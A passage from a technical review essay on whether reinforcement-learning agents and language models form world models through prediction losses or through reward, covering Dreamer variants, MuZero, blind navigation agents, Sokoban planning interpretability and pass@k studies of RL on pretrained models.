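*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduced another self-predicting agent, NE-Dreamer. It predicts the next image's features from the agent's history, with a loss that also discourages the features from duplicating one another. On four navigation and memory tasks with sparse rewards, it scored well above DreamerV3 and DreamerPro models of the same size. When Bredis and colleagues had it predict the current image's features instead, it lost almost all of that gain.

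NE-Dreamer and Dreamer-CDP both predict reward as well as features, and neither was tested on benchmarks with added distractors. Their results show that a world model can work without reconstruction, but they don't show whether predicting features filters out distractors such as a film. The linear theory suggests that self-prediction may discard random flicker but keep a clock, because the clock's hands are easy to predict.

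### Filtering without reward

*CF-JEPA* (2026) is the clearest case of a filter that does not use reward, since its training data contain no rewards or task labels. It divides the features into a part that the agent's actions influence and a part that changes independently of them, and the agent uses only the first part to choose its actions. This works well against background pixels and noise. According to the paper, it would fail if something interfered with the task itself, for example by blocking the view.

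Controllability is only a rough substitute for relevance. An agent controls its own shadow, which is usually useless to it, but may need information about a lamp it can't control. Fu and colleagues raise a related problem with predicting actions. When an arm pushes an object, the arm's movement is enough to identify the action, so the learned features may omit the object. In their experiments, a version of Dreamer that learned to recover actions instead of reconstructing images did worse than TIA, even though this version also predicted reward.

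CF-JEPA weakens the claim that an agent needs reward to ignore distractors. Reward still has a narrower role where controllability fails, because it can identify relevant things that the agent cannot influence and irrelevant things that the agent can influence.

### Learning to model and choosing what to model

When Dreamer was trained with video backgrounds, its predictive loss still produced a model, mostly of the video. Dreamer's collapse in this setting is sometimes taken as evidence that world models have to come from reward, but the experiment shows only that the loss led it to model the wrong content.

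*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) separates the contribution of reconstruction, which extracts information, from that of reward, which sorts it. Dreamer 4's tokenizer learns by reconstruction, without actions or rewards. Jha and colleagues froze it and trained a second encoder to sort its output into four groups, by controllability and by relevance to reward. Only the two controllable groups receive the action as an input, and only the two relevant groups have to predict the reward. The new model scored 14% higher than Dreamer 4 on tasks without distractors, and it kept background changes out of the reward-relevant groups.

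RePo relies more on reward. Its transition model still learns by matching a prediction to a later state, but only the reward term determines what information that state contains. A policy trained inside this model worked, so frequent rewards can supply much of what a usable world model contains. But RePo learns from reward through an explicit reward predictor, and its loss also includes a hand-designed term that makes the states predictable.

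The distractor experiments also limit what one can infer from DreamerV2, whose median score did not fall when its designers blocked the reward gradient. In Atari games, most of what changes on the screen belongs to the game, so reconstruction happens to capture roughly the right content. With a film playing in the background, blocking the reward gradient might hurt performance much more.

### Filters when reward is sparse

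A filter based on reward works only if the rewards vary. If every reward so far has been zero, an encoder that gives every image the same features satisfies the bisimulation loss exactly, because the distances, the reward differences and the predicted differences are all zero. A constant state also satisfies RePo's objective, since it predicts zero reward perfectly and uses none of the information the objective allows. In TIA, reward no longer affects how the two models divide the image, so the ball could end up in either. Other losses may keep some information in these networks, but reward cannot yet determine which information they keep.

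Fu and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem. Early in training, a random policy receives sparse, noisy rewards, and the distractor model can take over the reconstruction, leaving the task model without information the policy needs. They recommend a strong adversarial term at the start, and they expect TIA to do worse when rewards are very sparse.

A preliminary test by Deng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On the sparse-reward version of the pole-swinging task, Dreamer scored 820, TPC 770 and DreamerPro 813 with a plain background. With videos behind the pole, all three scored close to zero, so the team switched to a version with more frequent rewards, where DreamerPro reached 671 and TPC 521. The test does not show whether the agents failed to filter the images or failed to find the reward, but each problem makes the other worse. An agent that cannot see the pole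 clearly seldom gets it upright, and until it does, it receives no reward from which to learn that the pole matters.

Filters based on controllability or predictability avoid this circularity because they work before the first reward. They are therefore a more plausible source of a sparse-reward agent's early features than reward is, even if reward later corrects for what they missed.

### Accurate predictions and poor plans

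A model can also predict the right objects accurately but still work poorly for choosing actions. Three papers from 2026 examine this in LeWorldModel (LeWM), which learns to predict its next features from recorded behaviour, without rewards. To reach a goal shown in an image, it evaluates many action sequences and selects the one whose predicted final features are closest to those of the goal image.

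Closeness can mislead when there is a wall in the way. The features of two points on opposite sides may be similar although the route between them is long. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, add a loss that teaches the model how far apart states are in time. If a recorded trajectory reaches state $j$ from state $i$ after $\Delta$ steps, the model learns to answer whether $j$ is reachable within $h$ steps, and the label is

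$$y = 1 \text{ if } h \ge \Delta, \quad \text{otherwise } 0 .$$

The method also trains the model to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, as it must when planning. In a task with a wall, the full method raised success from 52.8% to 83.6%. The new training alone, with the original planner, raised it to 74.8%, so most of the improvement came from better features and predictions. In a task where LeWM already succeeded 91% of the time, the method made no real difference. The labels come only from the order of recorded frames, so training can make a model more useful for planning without any reward.

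Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, studied why prediction error is a poor guide. They repeatedly returned a simulator to the same state, ran different action sequences from it, and compared each true outcome $z_j$ with the predicted outcome $p_j$. For $K$ sequences, with averages $\bar z$ and $\bar p$, the error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac1K\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - \bar z\rVert^2 + \frac1K\sum_j \lVert (p_j-\bar p) - (z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2 .$$

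The error in the first term is the same for every sequence, while the second term measures errors in how their outcomes differ. Suppose two actions lead to outcomes of 10 and 12, and higher is better. A model that predicts 20 and 22 has a mean squared error of 100 but still identifies the better action. A model that predicts 11 for both has a mean squared error of only 1 but provides no basis for choosing between them.

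Min and colleagues tested four other types of world model on four tasks. The shared error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error, even though it left a larger total error. But when they tested LeWM by carrying out the chosen actions, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. The mismatch between prediction error and success was most extreme when LeWM's features collapsed. Removing the term that keeps those features varied cut prediction error by a factor of about ten thousand, but success fell on every task.

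In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) found that LeWM's features can also be too imprecise. Their cube-stacking task requires the robot's hand to finish within 2 cm of its target, but a linear probe recovered the hand's position from the features with a typical error of 3.2 cm. They added a loss that trains the features to encode the positions that decide success, and discarded the extra output after training. Success on the stacking task rose by 5.1 percentage points from 30.1%, and success on two other tasks rose by 3.5 and 3.4 points. Each figure comes from a single trained model per condition.

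Training on the hand's position alone can improve encoding, reducing the probe's error to 0.14 cm, but it did not significantly change success at stacking. Training on quantities that the success test ignores made no significant difference either. Hara and Suzuki's method uses no reward gradient, and its labels come from positions recorded in demonstrations. But the designer selects those labels based on how the task measures success, so the choice of auxiliary loss still brings information about the goal into the world model.

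## Evidence from agents trained by reward alone

Most of the experiments so far trained the agent with a loss for predicting, reconstructing or comparing observations. They show that such a loss can produce a world model, but they cannot show that an agent needs the loss to form one. Several groups have therefore looked for world models in agents trained only on reward, and found them in some. These findings are the strongest evidence against the idea that world models come from auxiliary losses, though their strength depends on how often the agents received reward and how much of the model their designers had built in.

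### Filling in missing observations

An agent that always sees its surroundings may have little use for a model of them. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, created a need for one by hiding most of the observations, a method they call observational dropout. At each step, the policy receives the real observation $o_t$ with probability $p$. Otherwise it receives a substitute from a second network $m$, which works from the policy's previous input and the last action:

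$$x_t = \begin{cases} o_t & \text{with probability } p,\\ m(x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The policy receives no signal indicating whether its input $x_t$ is real. When several substitutes occur in a row, $m$ takes its own output as input, so errors can build up until the next real observation. No loss compares the substitutes with what the agent would have seen. Training adjusts the policy and $m$ together, only to increase total reward.

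In the main task, a cart on a track has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. The agent still solved the task when it saw only 10% of the frames, and at 5% it succeeded about half the time. To find out what the model $m$ had learned, the team trained new policies entirely inside it and tested them on the real cart. The best models came from agents that had seen about 3% to 5% of frames. Policies trained in these models could swing the real pole up and balance it for a short time, but did not completely solve the task. When frames were plentiful, $m$ never learned the dynamics, because the policy could do well without it.

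Some of these models were even better for training new policies than a same-sized model trained to predict the next observation. That advantage disappeared when the team made the predictive model ten times wider.

Success in training a new policy is only a rough measure of a model's accuracy. Freeman and colleagues show that even a model with random coefficients often works for the easier task of keeping an upright pole balanced, because a controller that stabilises the random system often stabilises the real one too. No linear controller can swing the pole up, so success at that task is better evidence of accuracy. The models were still inaccurate in places, and in one of them the best policy balanced the pole at a slant.

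In a second experiment, the agent sees a 5 by 5 window of a grid and has to collect apples and avoid fires. If it moves right, everything in the window should shift one square left. A convolutional version of $m$, which applies the same small rule at every square, learned such shifts for some moves. A typical one was reliable only for moving down and right. A fully connected version had about nine times as many parameters. Policies that used it did almost as well, but its outputs bore no recognisable relation to the real observations. It may have served as a kind of memory instead of a prediction. Reward alone was therefore not enough to make the substitutes look like observations, and the convolutional design also contributed.

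Freeman and colleagues also chose in advance that $m$ would take an observation and an action and return an observation. The swing-up result shows that reward can train a transition model without a predictive loss, but they had provided a component for the model and made the task depend on that component.

### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, a DeepMind agent that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, also has a component meant for a transition model. Unlike the cart's model, this one is part of a planner. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe it as three functions:

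$$z^0 = h(o_t), \qquad (z^{k+1}, u^k) = g(z^k, a_{t+k}), \qquad (\pi^k, v^k) = f(z^k).$$

The encoder $h$ turns the observation into a state $z^0$. The transition function $g$ takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a predicted reward $u^k$. The function $f$ predicts a policy and a value from any state, real or imagined. Before each real move, MuZero uses these functions to search a tree of possible moves.

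For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, runs $g$ through the recorded actions and adds up three errors at each step:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \left[\, \ell(u^k, r_{t+k}) + \ell(v^k, v^{\text{target}}_{t+k}) + \ell(\pi^k, \pi^{\text{search}}_{t+k}) \,\right].$$

The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the discounted sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows them. The policy target is the share of the search that went to each move. All three targets come from reward, directly or through the search, and none depends on what the next image looked like. In the maze, the model would have to learn which moves lead to the exit, but it would not have to represent the clock on the wall.

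Such a model can be wrong about where an action leads and still give the right values. The value equivalence principle, which Grimm and colleagues proposed in 2020, defines when this happens. Take a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a value to every state. A model with rewards $\tilde r$ and transition probabilities $\tilde P$ is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every state $s$, every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$,

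$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

Each side gives the expected value of taking one step and then collecting $v$. Suppose that "up" leads from some maze square to square A, which is five moves from the exit and so has a value of $0.95^4$, or about 0.81. A model that sends the agent to square B instead, in another corner but also five moves from the exit, passes this test. It fails if the test also includes the value function for a second exit, three moves from A and nine from B, because that function gives the two squares different values, about 0.90 and 0.66.

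*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the set of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and value functions grow, until only the true model is left. An agent with one goal therefore has much more freedom to model its environment wrongly than one with many goals, which is also why the theorems about general agents require competence at many goals. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses a related standard, which requires only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value. According to He and colleagues, the paper proves that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error under this standard.

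### What MuZero's model can predict

A small upper bound would guarantee a good model, but training may not make the bound small. Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two simple control tasks, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They ran sequences of actions through the learned models and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones.

The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were almost perfect over short sequences, but the errors grew with each further step, even within the 5 or 10 steps that the training loss covered. Errors were also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training made very inaccurate predictions for the better policy that the same agent later learned. Reward had influenced the model through the data that the policy generated, as well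 as through gradients.

He et al. tested the agent's learned model by searching without the learned policy and value function that usually guide the search. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, although it worked in all three when given the environment's true rules. When the learned policy guided the search, planning raised the score in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but in Breakout it did no better than the learned policy alone. The policy keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The model's lower accuracy on unfamiliar actions limits how far planning can improve on the policy.

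He et al. suggest that the model may help MuZero mainly by giving it better features for estimating values and choosing moves. Planning did substantially improve scores in the complete agent, which also uses its value function in the search. So training on reward gave MuZero a model that helps it act but cannot reliably evaluate unfamiliar plans.

EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, adds a self-prediction loss called a consistency loss. He et al. caution that their findings may not apply to agents with extra losses like this one. They expect such losses to help a model generalise when data are scarce, because observations provide a richer signal than rewards and values. If so, auxiliary losses would improve a kind of model that reward can already train.

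### Maps in the memory of blind agents

MuZero and Freeman's agents had a component built to hold a model. The case against auxiliary losses is stronger if a model develops in a model-free agent, which has no component designed to predict its environment. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a model in agents that had to navigate 3D scans of real houses without vision. Each agent receives its position and heading relative to its starting point, and the coordinates of its goal. Its network is an ordinary LSTM, whose memory is not laid out like a map.

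The agent reached the goal 95% of the time in houses it had never visited. Its path efficiency, a score that combines success with how close the route is to the shortest one, was 62.9%. A hand-written program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored only 46%, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall. With no memory of earlier steps, the agent almost always failed, and its performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps.

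To find out what the memory contained, the team waited until an agent reached its goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent, trained separately to use such memories, had a path efficiency of 85.0% and took shortcuts past detours the first agent had made. The memory worked equally well for the journey back. Second agents given a blank memory, or one from an untrained network that had followed the same route, scored about 13 points lower. This gap measures the memory's value more fairly than the 22-point difference between the first and second agents.

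Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area covered by either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory. The plans were rough, but they sometimes included walls that the agent had never touched, such as the far side of a corridor. The drawing network must have supplied some of this from what it had learned about how houses look.

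Reward had trained the network to build maps from experience, but it did not supply the map of any particular house. The agent received no reward during these tests, so it must have built each map from its own movements and collisions. An agent trained in only one house, with a fixed coordinate system, memorized the shortest routes. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera, and suggest that these agents had easier ways to succeed. Similarly, the agent with the cart developed a model only when it could not rely on what it saw. Maximising reward can favour a world model in one version of a task and not in another, even when the goal is the same.

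### Plans in Sokoban agents

The blind agents' memories represent where they can go, but the experiments do not show whether the network uses these memories to predict the results of moves. Researchers have studied this question most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

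Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC on this game using only a policy and a value function. The version that later researchers examined has three layers of memory and runs through them three times before each move. The memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square. After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. When the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving, it solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels.

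Improvement with extra time suggests planning, but behaviour alone cannot show what the network computes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained probes on the memory of a DRC agent. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever would. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe is linear. For a possible answer $k$, such as "left" or "never", it computes

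$$l_k = w_k^\top g_{x,y},$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 numbers for the square and $w_k$ is a learned list of weights. These probes did far better than similar probes trained on the picture of the board, so the network had computed something that was not easy to read from its input. When the agent had to wait before moving, the predictions became more accurate with each extra round of computation.

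Bush and colleagues then changed the memory to see whether the agent's behaviour would follow. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's own weights to the memory:

$$g_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

Researchers added the weights that trained probes had learned for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for a direction to squares at the start of the long one. The change counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, it succeeded 90% to 99% of the time for routes the agent walks and 56% to 81% for routes along which it pushes a box. Weights from untrained probes succeeded 4% to 34% of the time. During training, the plan developed at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

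### Decodable features and features in use

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues, whose definition of a world model distinguishes used from unused information, give an example in which one part of a layer encodes the state of the world but later layers read only the other part. A probe on the whole layer would find the state, but this encoding would fail their test for a causal model because altering it would not affect the output.

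In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) applied both tests to several features of their own DRC agent on difficult standard levels. The probe score in the table is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The last two columns show how often altering the feature changed the agent's action as intended. The "best case" counts a success if the agent could be steered in any of the alternative directions.

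| Feature | Probe score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probes could read the agent's next box about as well as its direction of movement, but changing either feature rarely changed what the agent did. Only changes to the plan for the boxes had a large effect. A small effect does not prove that the network makes no use of a feature, because the researchers altered only one square at a time and left the old plan in the rest of the memory. This may explain part of the difference from the results of Bush and colleagues, who altered whole routes in levels they had designed for the purpose.

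Decoding alone is weak evidence of planning. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict the next five moves of several Sokoban agents. The internal activations of DRC improved the predictions moderately, but so did those of IMPALA, an agent that shows no sign of planning. Activations can make an agent easier to predict just by encoding the current board in a form that is easier to predict from.

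The same study tried to predict whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen empty square within five steps. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents left the square out of their representation because it had no effect on reward. This is hard to reconcile with the probes of Bush and colleagues, which could predict whether the agent would step onto any given square. The difference may come from training, since the agents in this study trained for 25 million steps, a tenth as many as the agent Bush and colleagues examined.

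### A transition model in the weights

A plan lists future moves but doesn't model what they do. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) investigates the mechanism that constructs the plan and identifies part of a transition model in the network's weights.

The researchers found that the plan can be read without a probe. Each of the 32 numbers at a square belongs to a channel, which holds one value for every square on the board, and 59 of the network's 96 channels represent future movement. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 points, and doing it to a random 37 of the movement channels lowered it by 41.3.

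The network builds the plan by extending paths one square at a time. Small grids of weights, called kernels, copy activity in a "right" channel to the next square on the right, and other kernels do the same for the other directions. These kernels therefore encode how each move changes a position. Some extend paths forward from the boxes, while others extend them backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that an alternative can form. Where two paths conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

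The researchers used this account to change what the agent could do. DRC had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. They also found similar kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

This is the clearest evidence that reward alone can produce part of a transition model in a model-free agent. There is also good evidence that the agent uses that model, since the plan it builds controls the boxes. It is less clear whether the agent searches by scoring different plans and picking the best, as the definition of a mesa-optimizer requires. Bush and colleagues describe examples in which the agent seems to reject a bad route and find a better one. The 2024 study found no stored value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare plans this way.

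DRC's architecture made this model easy to learn because its memory was already laid out like the board. Its layers also apply the same rule to every square and its neighbours, so "one square to the right" is among the simplest operations it can perform. An LSTM without this layout solved only 74% of levels after a billion steps, and the fully connected LSTM the team tested did not improve with extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another type of network and in a second game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

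### How sparse the rewards were

The table compares these agents' rewards, their training, and what the designers supplied. For Freeman's experiments, the number of episodes is the number of network variants times the number of episodes each one played times the number of training rounds.

| Agent and study | Reward | Training | Supplied by the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, Freeman and colleagues | Every step, for a centred cart and an upright pole | About 61 million episodes | A network that turns an observation and an action into an observation |
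| Apples and fires, Freeman and colleagues | 1 per step, 6 per apple, −8 per fire | 128,000 episodes | The same, with a convolutional version |
| Racing car, Freeman and colleagues | For each new piece of track | 256,000 episodes | The same, plus an image encoder trained by reconstruction |
| MuZero, He and colleagues | Every step in the control tasks, each brick in Breakout | 100,000 to 1 million training steps | A transition function and a tree search |
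| Blind navigation, Wijmans and colleagues | Every step, for progress towards the goal, plus 2.5 for success | About 2 billion steps | Exact position and heading |
| Sokoban, Guez and colleagues | 1 per box placed, −1 per box removed, 10 per level, −0.01 per step | 1 billion steps | Memory laid out like the board, repeated computation |
| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues | Similar to Guez and colleagues | 250 million steps | The same, with a symbolic board as input |
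| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues | The same, but −0.1 per step | More than 200 million steps | The same, with one pixel per square as input |
| Grid navigation, Guez and colleagues | 1 at the goal, −1 at an obstacle, −0.01 per other step | 10 million steps | Memory laid out like the grid, repeated computation |

The racing car does not belong with the others as a test of reward alone, because reconstruction had already trained its encoder. The blind agents had no auxiliary loss, but their reward was very informative. At each ordinary step it was

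$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1} - 0.001,$$

where $d_t$ is the length of the shortest walkable route to the goal. An agent that walked into a dead end lost reward with every step, even if it was getting closer to the goal in a straight line. Like a reward for each move closer to the maze's exit, this one depends on knowing the layout and can carry far more than one bit per episode.

Sokoban's reward is much sparser. The penalty for each step is constant, so it reflects only how long the agent took. A typical training level takes about 30 moves to solve, and an agent that never pushes a box off a target receives any other reward on only four of those moves. But it is rewarded for placing its first box long before it can solve a level. The 900,000 training levels also vary in difficulty, and Guez and colleagues think the easier ones prepared the agent for the harder ones. Networks trained on only 1,000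 levels solved a smaller share even of those levels, which the team attributes to the difficulty of finding successes to learn from.

The amount of training also matters, because a billion steps contain more than eight million episodes of at most 120 steps each. That is enough to learn the rules of Sokoban even if each episode provides only one bit of information. The experiments show that a reward with partial credit can shape a transition model over many episodes, but they do not test the early period before an agent has earned any reward.

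Grid navigation is the task most like the maze with one exit. The agent, goal and obstacles change places each episode, and apart from a small penalty per step, the only reward comes at the end. DRC solved 30% of these grids after a million steps and 99% after ten million. Random placement puts some goals close to the start, which makes early success easier. Guez and colleagues measured only the agent's behaviour in this task, so its success does not show whether it contained a transition model. An ordinary convolutional network without memory also solved 90% of the grids.

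In Go, MuZero faced a sparse reward, which came only at the end of the game. Unlike AlphaZero, it had to learn the model it searched with, and it did so without a loss for predicting the board. This is strong evidence against the general claim that sparse reward cannot train a transition model. Self-play made the problem easier because almost every game has a winner, which gave MuZero examples of success from the start of training. MuZero's playing strength is also an imperfect measure of its model's quality, since He and colleagues cite later work in which an improved version played Go well with only two or four simulations per move.

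These researchers found a map or a plan in several model-free agents, but none of those agents had learned from a reward given only for final success. A direct test would be to train a network like DRC on the grid task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then look for path-extending weights and check whether altering them changes the agent's route.

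## Evidence from language models: pretraining followed by reinforcement learning

Many large language models learn to solve maths problems from a sparse reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights that were already trained to predict text during pretraining, whereas the Sokoban agents start from random weights. These language models are by far the largest systems trained first on prediction and then on sparse reward.

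An auxiliary loss runs alongside the reward, whereas the prediction loss in pretraining usually stops before the reward starts. During pretraining, the network therefore receives no reward gradient and does not collect its own data by seeking reward. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their racing car agent in the same order, but froze its world model before the controller learned to drive. In a language model, reinforcement learning can change every weight, and the reward objective does not require the network's predictions to stay accurate.

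Pretraining also makes the first successes possible. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model make several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. An attempt with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of eight attempts is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such a problem provides no learning signal. A network with random weights would be in this position on almost every problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the same contrast with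 games. Agents can learn Go or Atari from scratch, but the number of possible texts is so large that a language model without pretraining would hardly ever find the reward.

### Counting the problems a model can solve

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Ordinary accuracy cannot settle this, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts looks almost the same as one that never solves it. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the expected value for that problem is

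$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

If each attempt has probability $p = 0.01$ of being correct, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 1% for one attempt and 92% for 256. To reduce noise, the team drew $n \ge k$ attempts, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that $k$ of them chosen at random would include at least one correct attempt, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

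The table follows Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, as it trained on competition maths problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

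Reinforcement learning more than quadrupled the model's first-attempt accuracy on the training problems, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved slightly fewer problems than the original. Given many attempts at the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the original model solved 23 and a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain its successes.

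By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did better than its original version at every value of $k$. This training is next-token prediction on new text, so the result fits the idea that prediction supplies the content. However, DeepSeek-R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, so reward had already influenced what that text contained.

### Longer and broader training

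Others have replied that the training in such tests was too short or too narrow. Cai and colleagues cite research on prolonged training (ProRL) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled runs can extend what a model can solve. *BroRL* (2025) instead increases the number of attempts per problem. Its analysis shows that an update can lower the total probability of correct answers because of answers the model did not sample, and that this effect shrinks as the number of attempts grows. In a simulation, large groups of attempts eliminated these drops. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 attempts to 32, which raised pass@k slightly, but the original model still scored higher at large $k$.

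Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the fall in pass@256 hides real gains. If one of eight training attempts at a problem is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it concentrates the model on the solutions it already favours, and rare solutions to other problems can disappear. The team tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

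Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Their method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it to the group, so training still makes the failed answers less likely. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the original model's. Their final method, which gives most weight to problems where every attempt fails, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger test sets it gained at most 0.4 points.

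A problem that becomes solvable in this sense may not require a new ability. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, there is a 77% chance that 256 attempts will all fail. If training then raises the rate to one in a hundred, the problem will probably count as newly solvable, even though the model could already solve it. No test with a limited number of attempts can fully distinguish a new ability from a very rare one that training has amplified.

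Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, ran the largest of these experiments, on a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training, then levelled off while accuracy at the first attempt kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. But they say the discovered patterns had been dormant since pretraining, and they call the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound". Size made a large difference. The trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a model a tenth as large reached 72% after 5,200.

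Some of the early rise may come from better formatting, since the grading program marks a correct solution wrong if the answer is not in the required place. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that formatting changed first and reasoning improved more slowly. The paper also examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29, each within 64 attempts. However, when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

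The biggest increase in pass@256 comes from combining reinforcement learning with imitation. Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This suggests that a few worked examples can make problems learnable through reinforcement learning, but it does not show that reinforcement learning can produce the solutions unaided.

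On balance, this evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and sometimes extends them. But pass@k measures correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about world models. A network could represent problems more accurately without solving more of them, or it could solve more of them just by learning to check its work.

### Random rewards

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took the information out of the reward altogether. They handed out rewards at random, regardless of what the model answered. If $R$ is the reward, $C$ records whether the answer was correct, $X$ is the problem and $H$ is everything that happened earlier in training, then

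$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0 .$$

The reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from what the network had already learned and from the text of the prompts.

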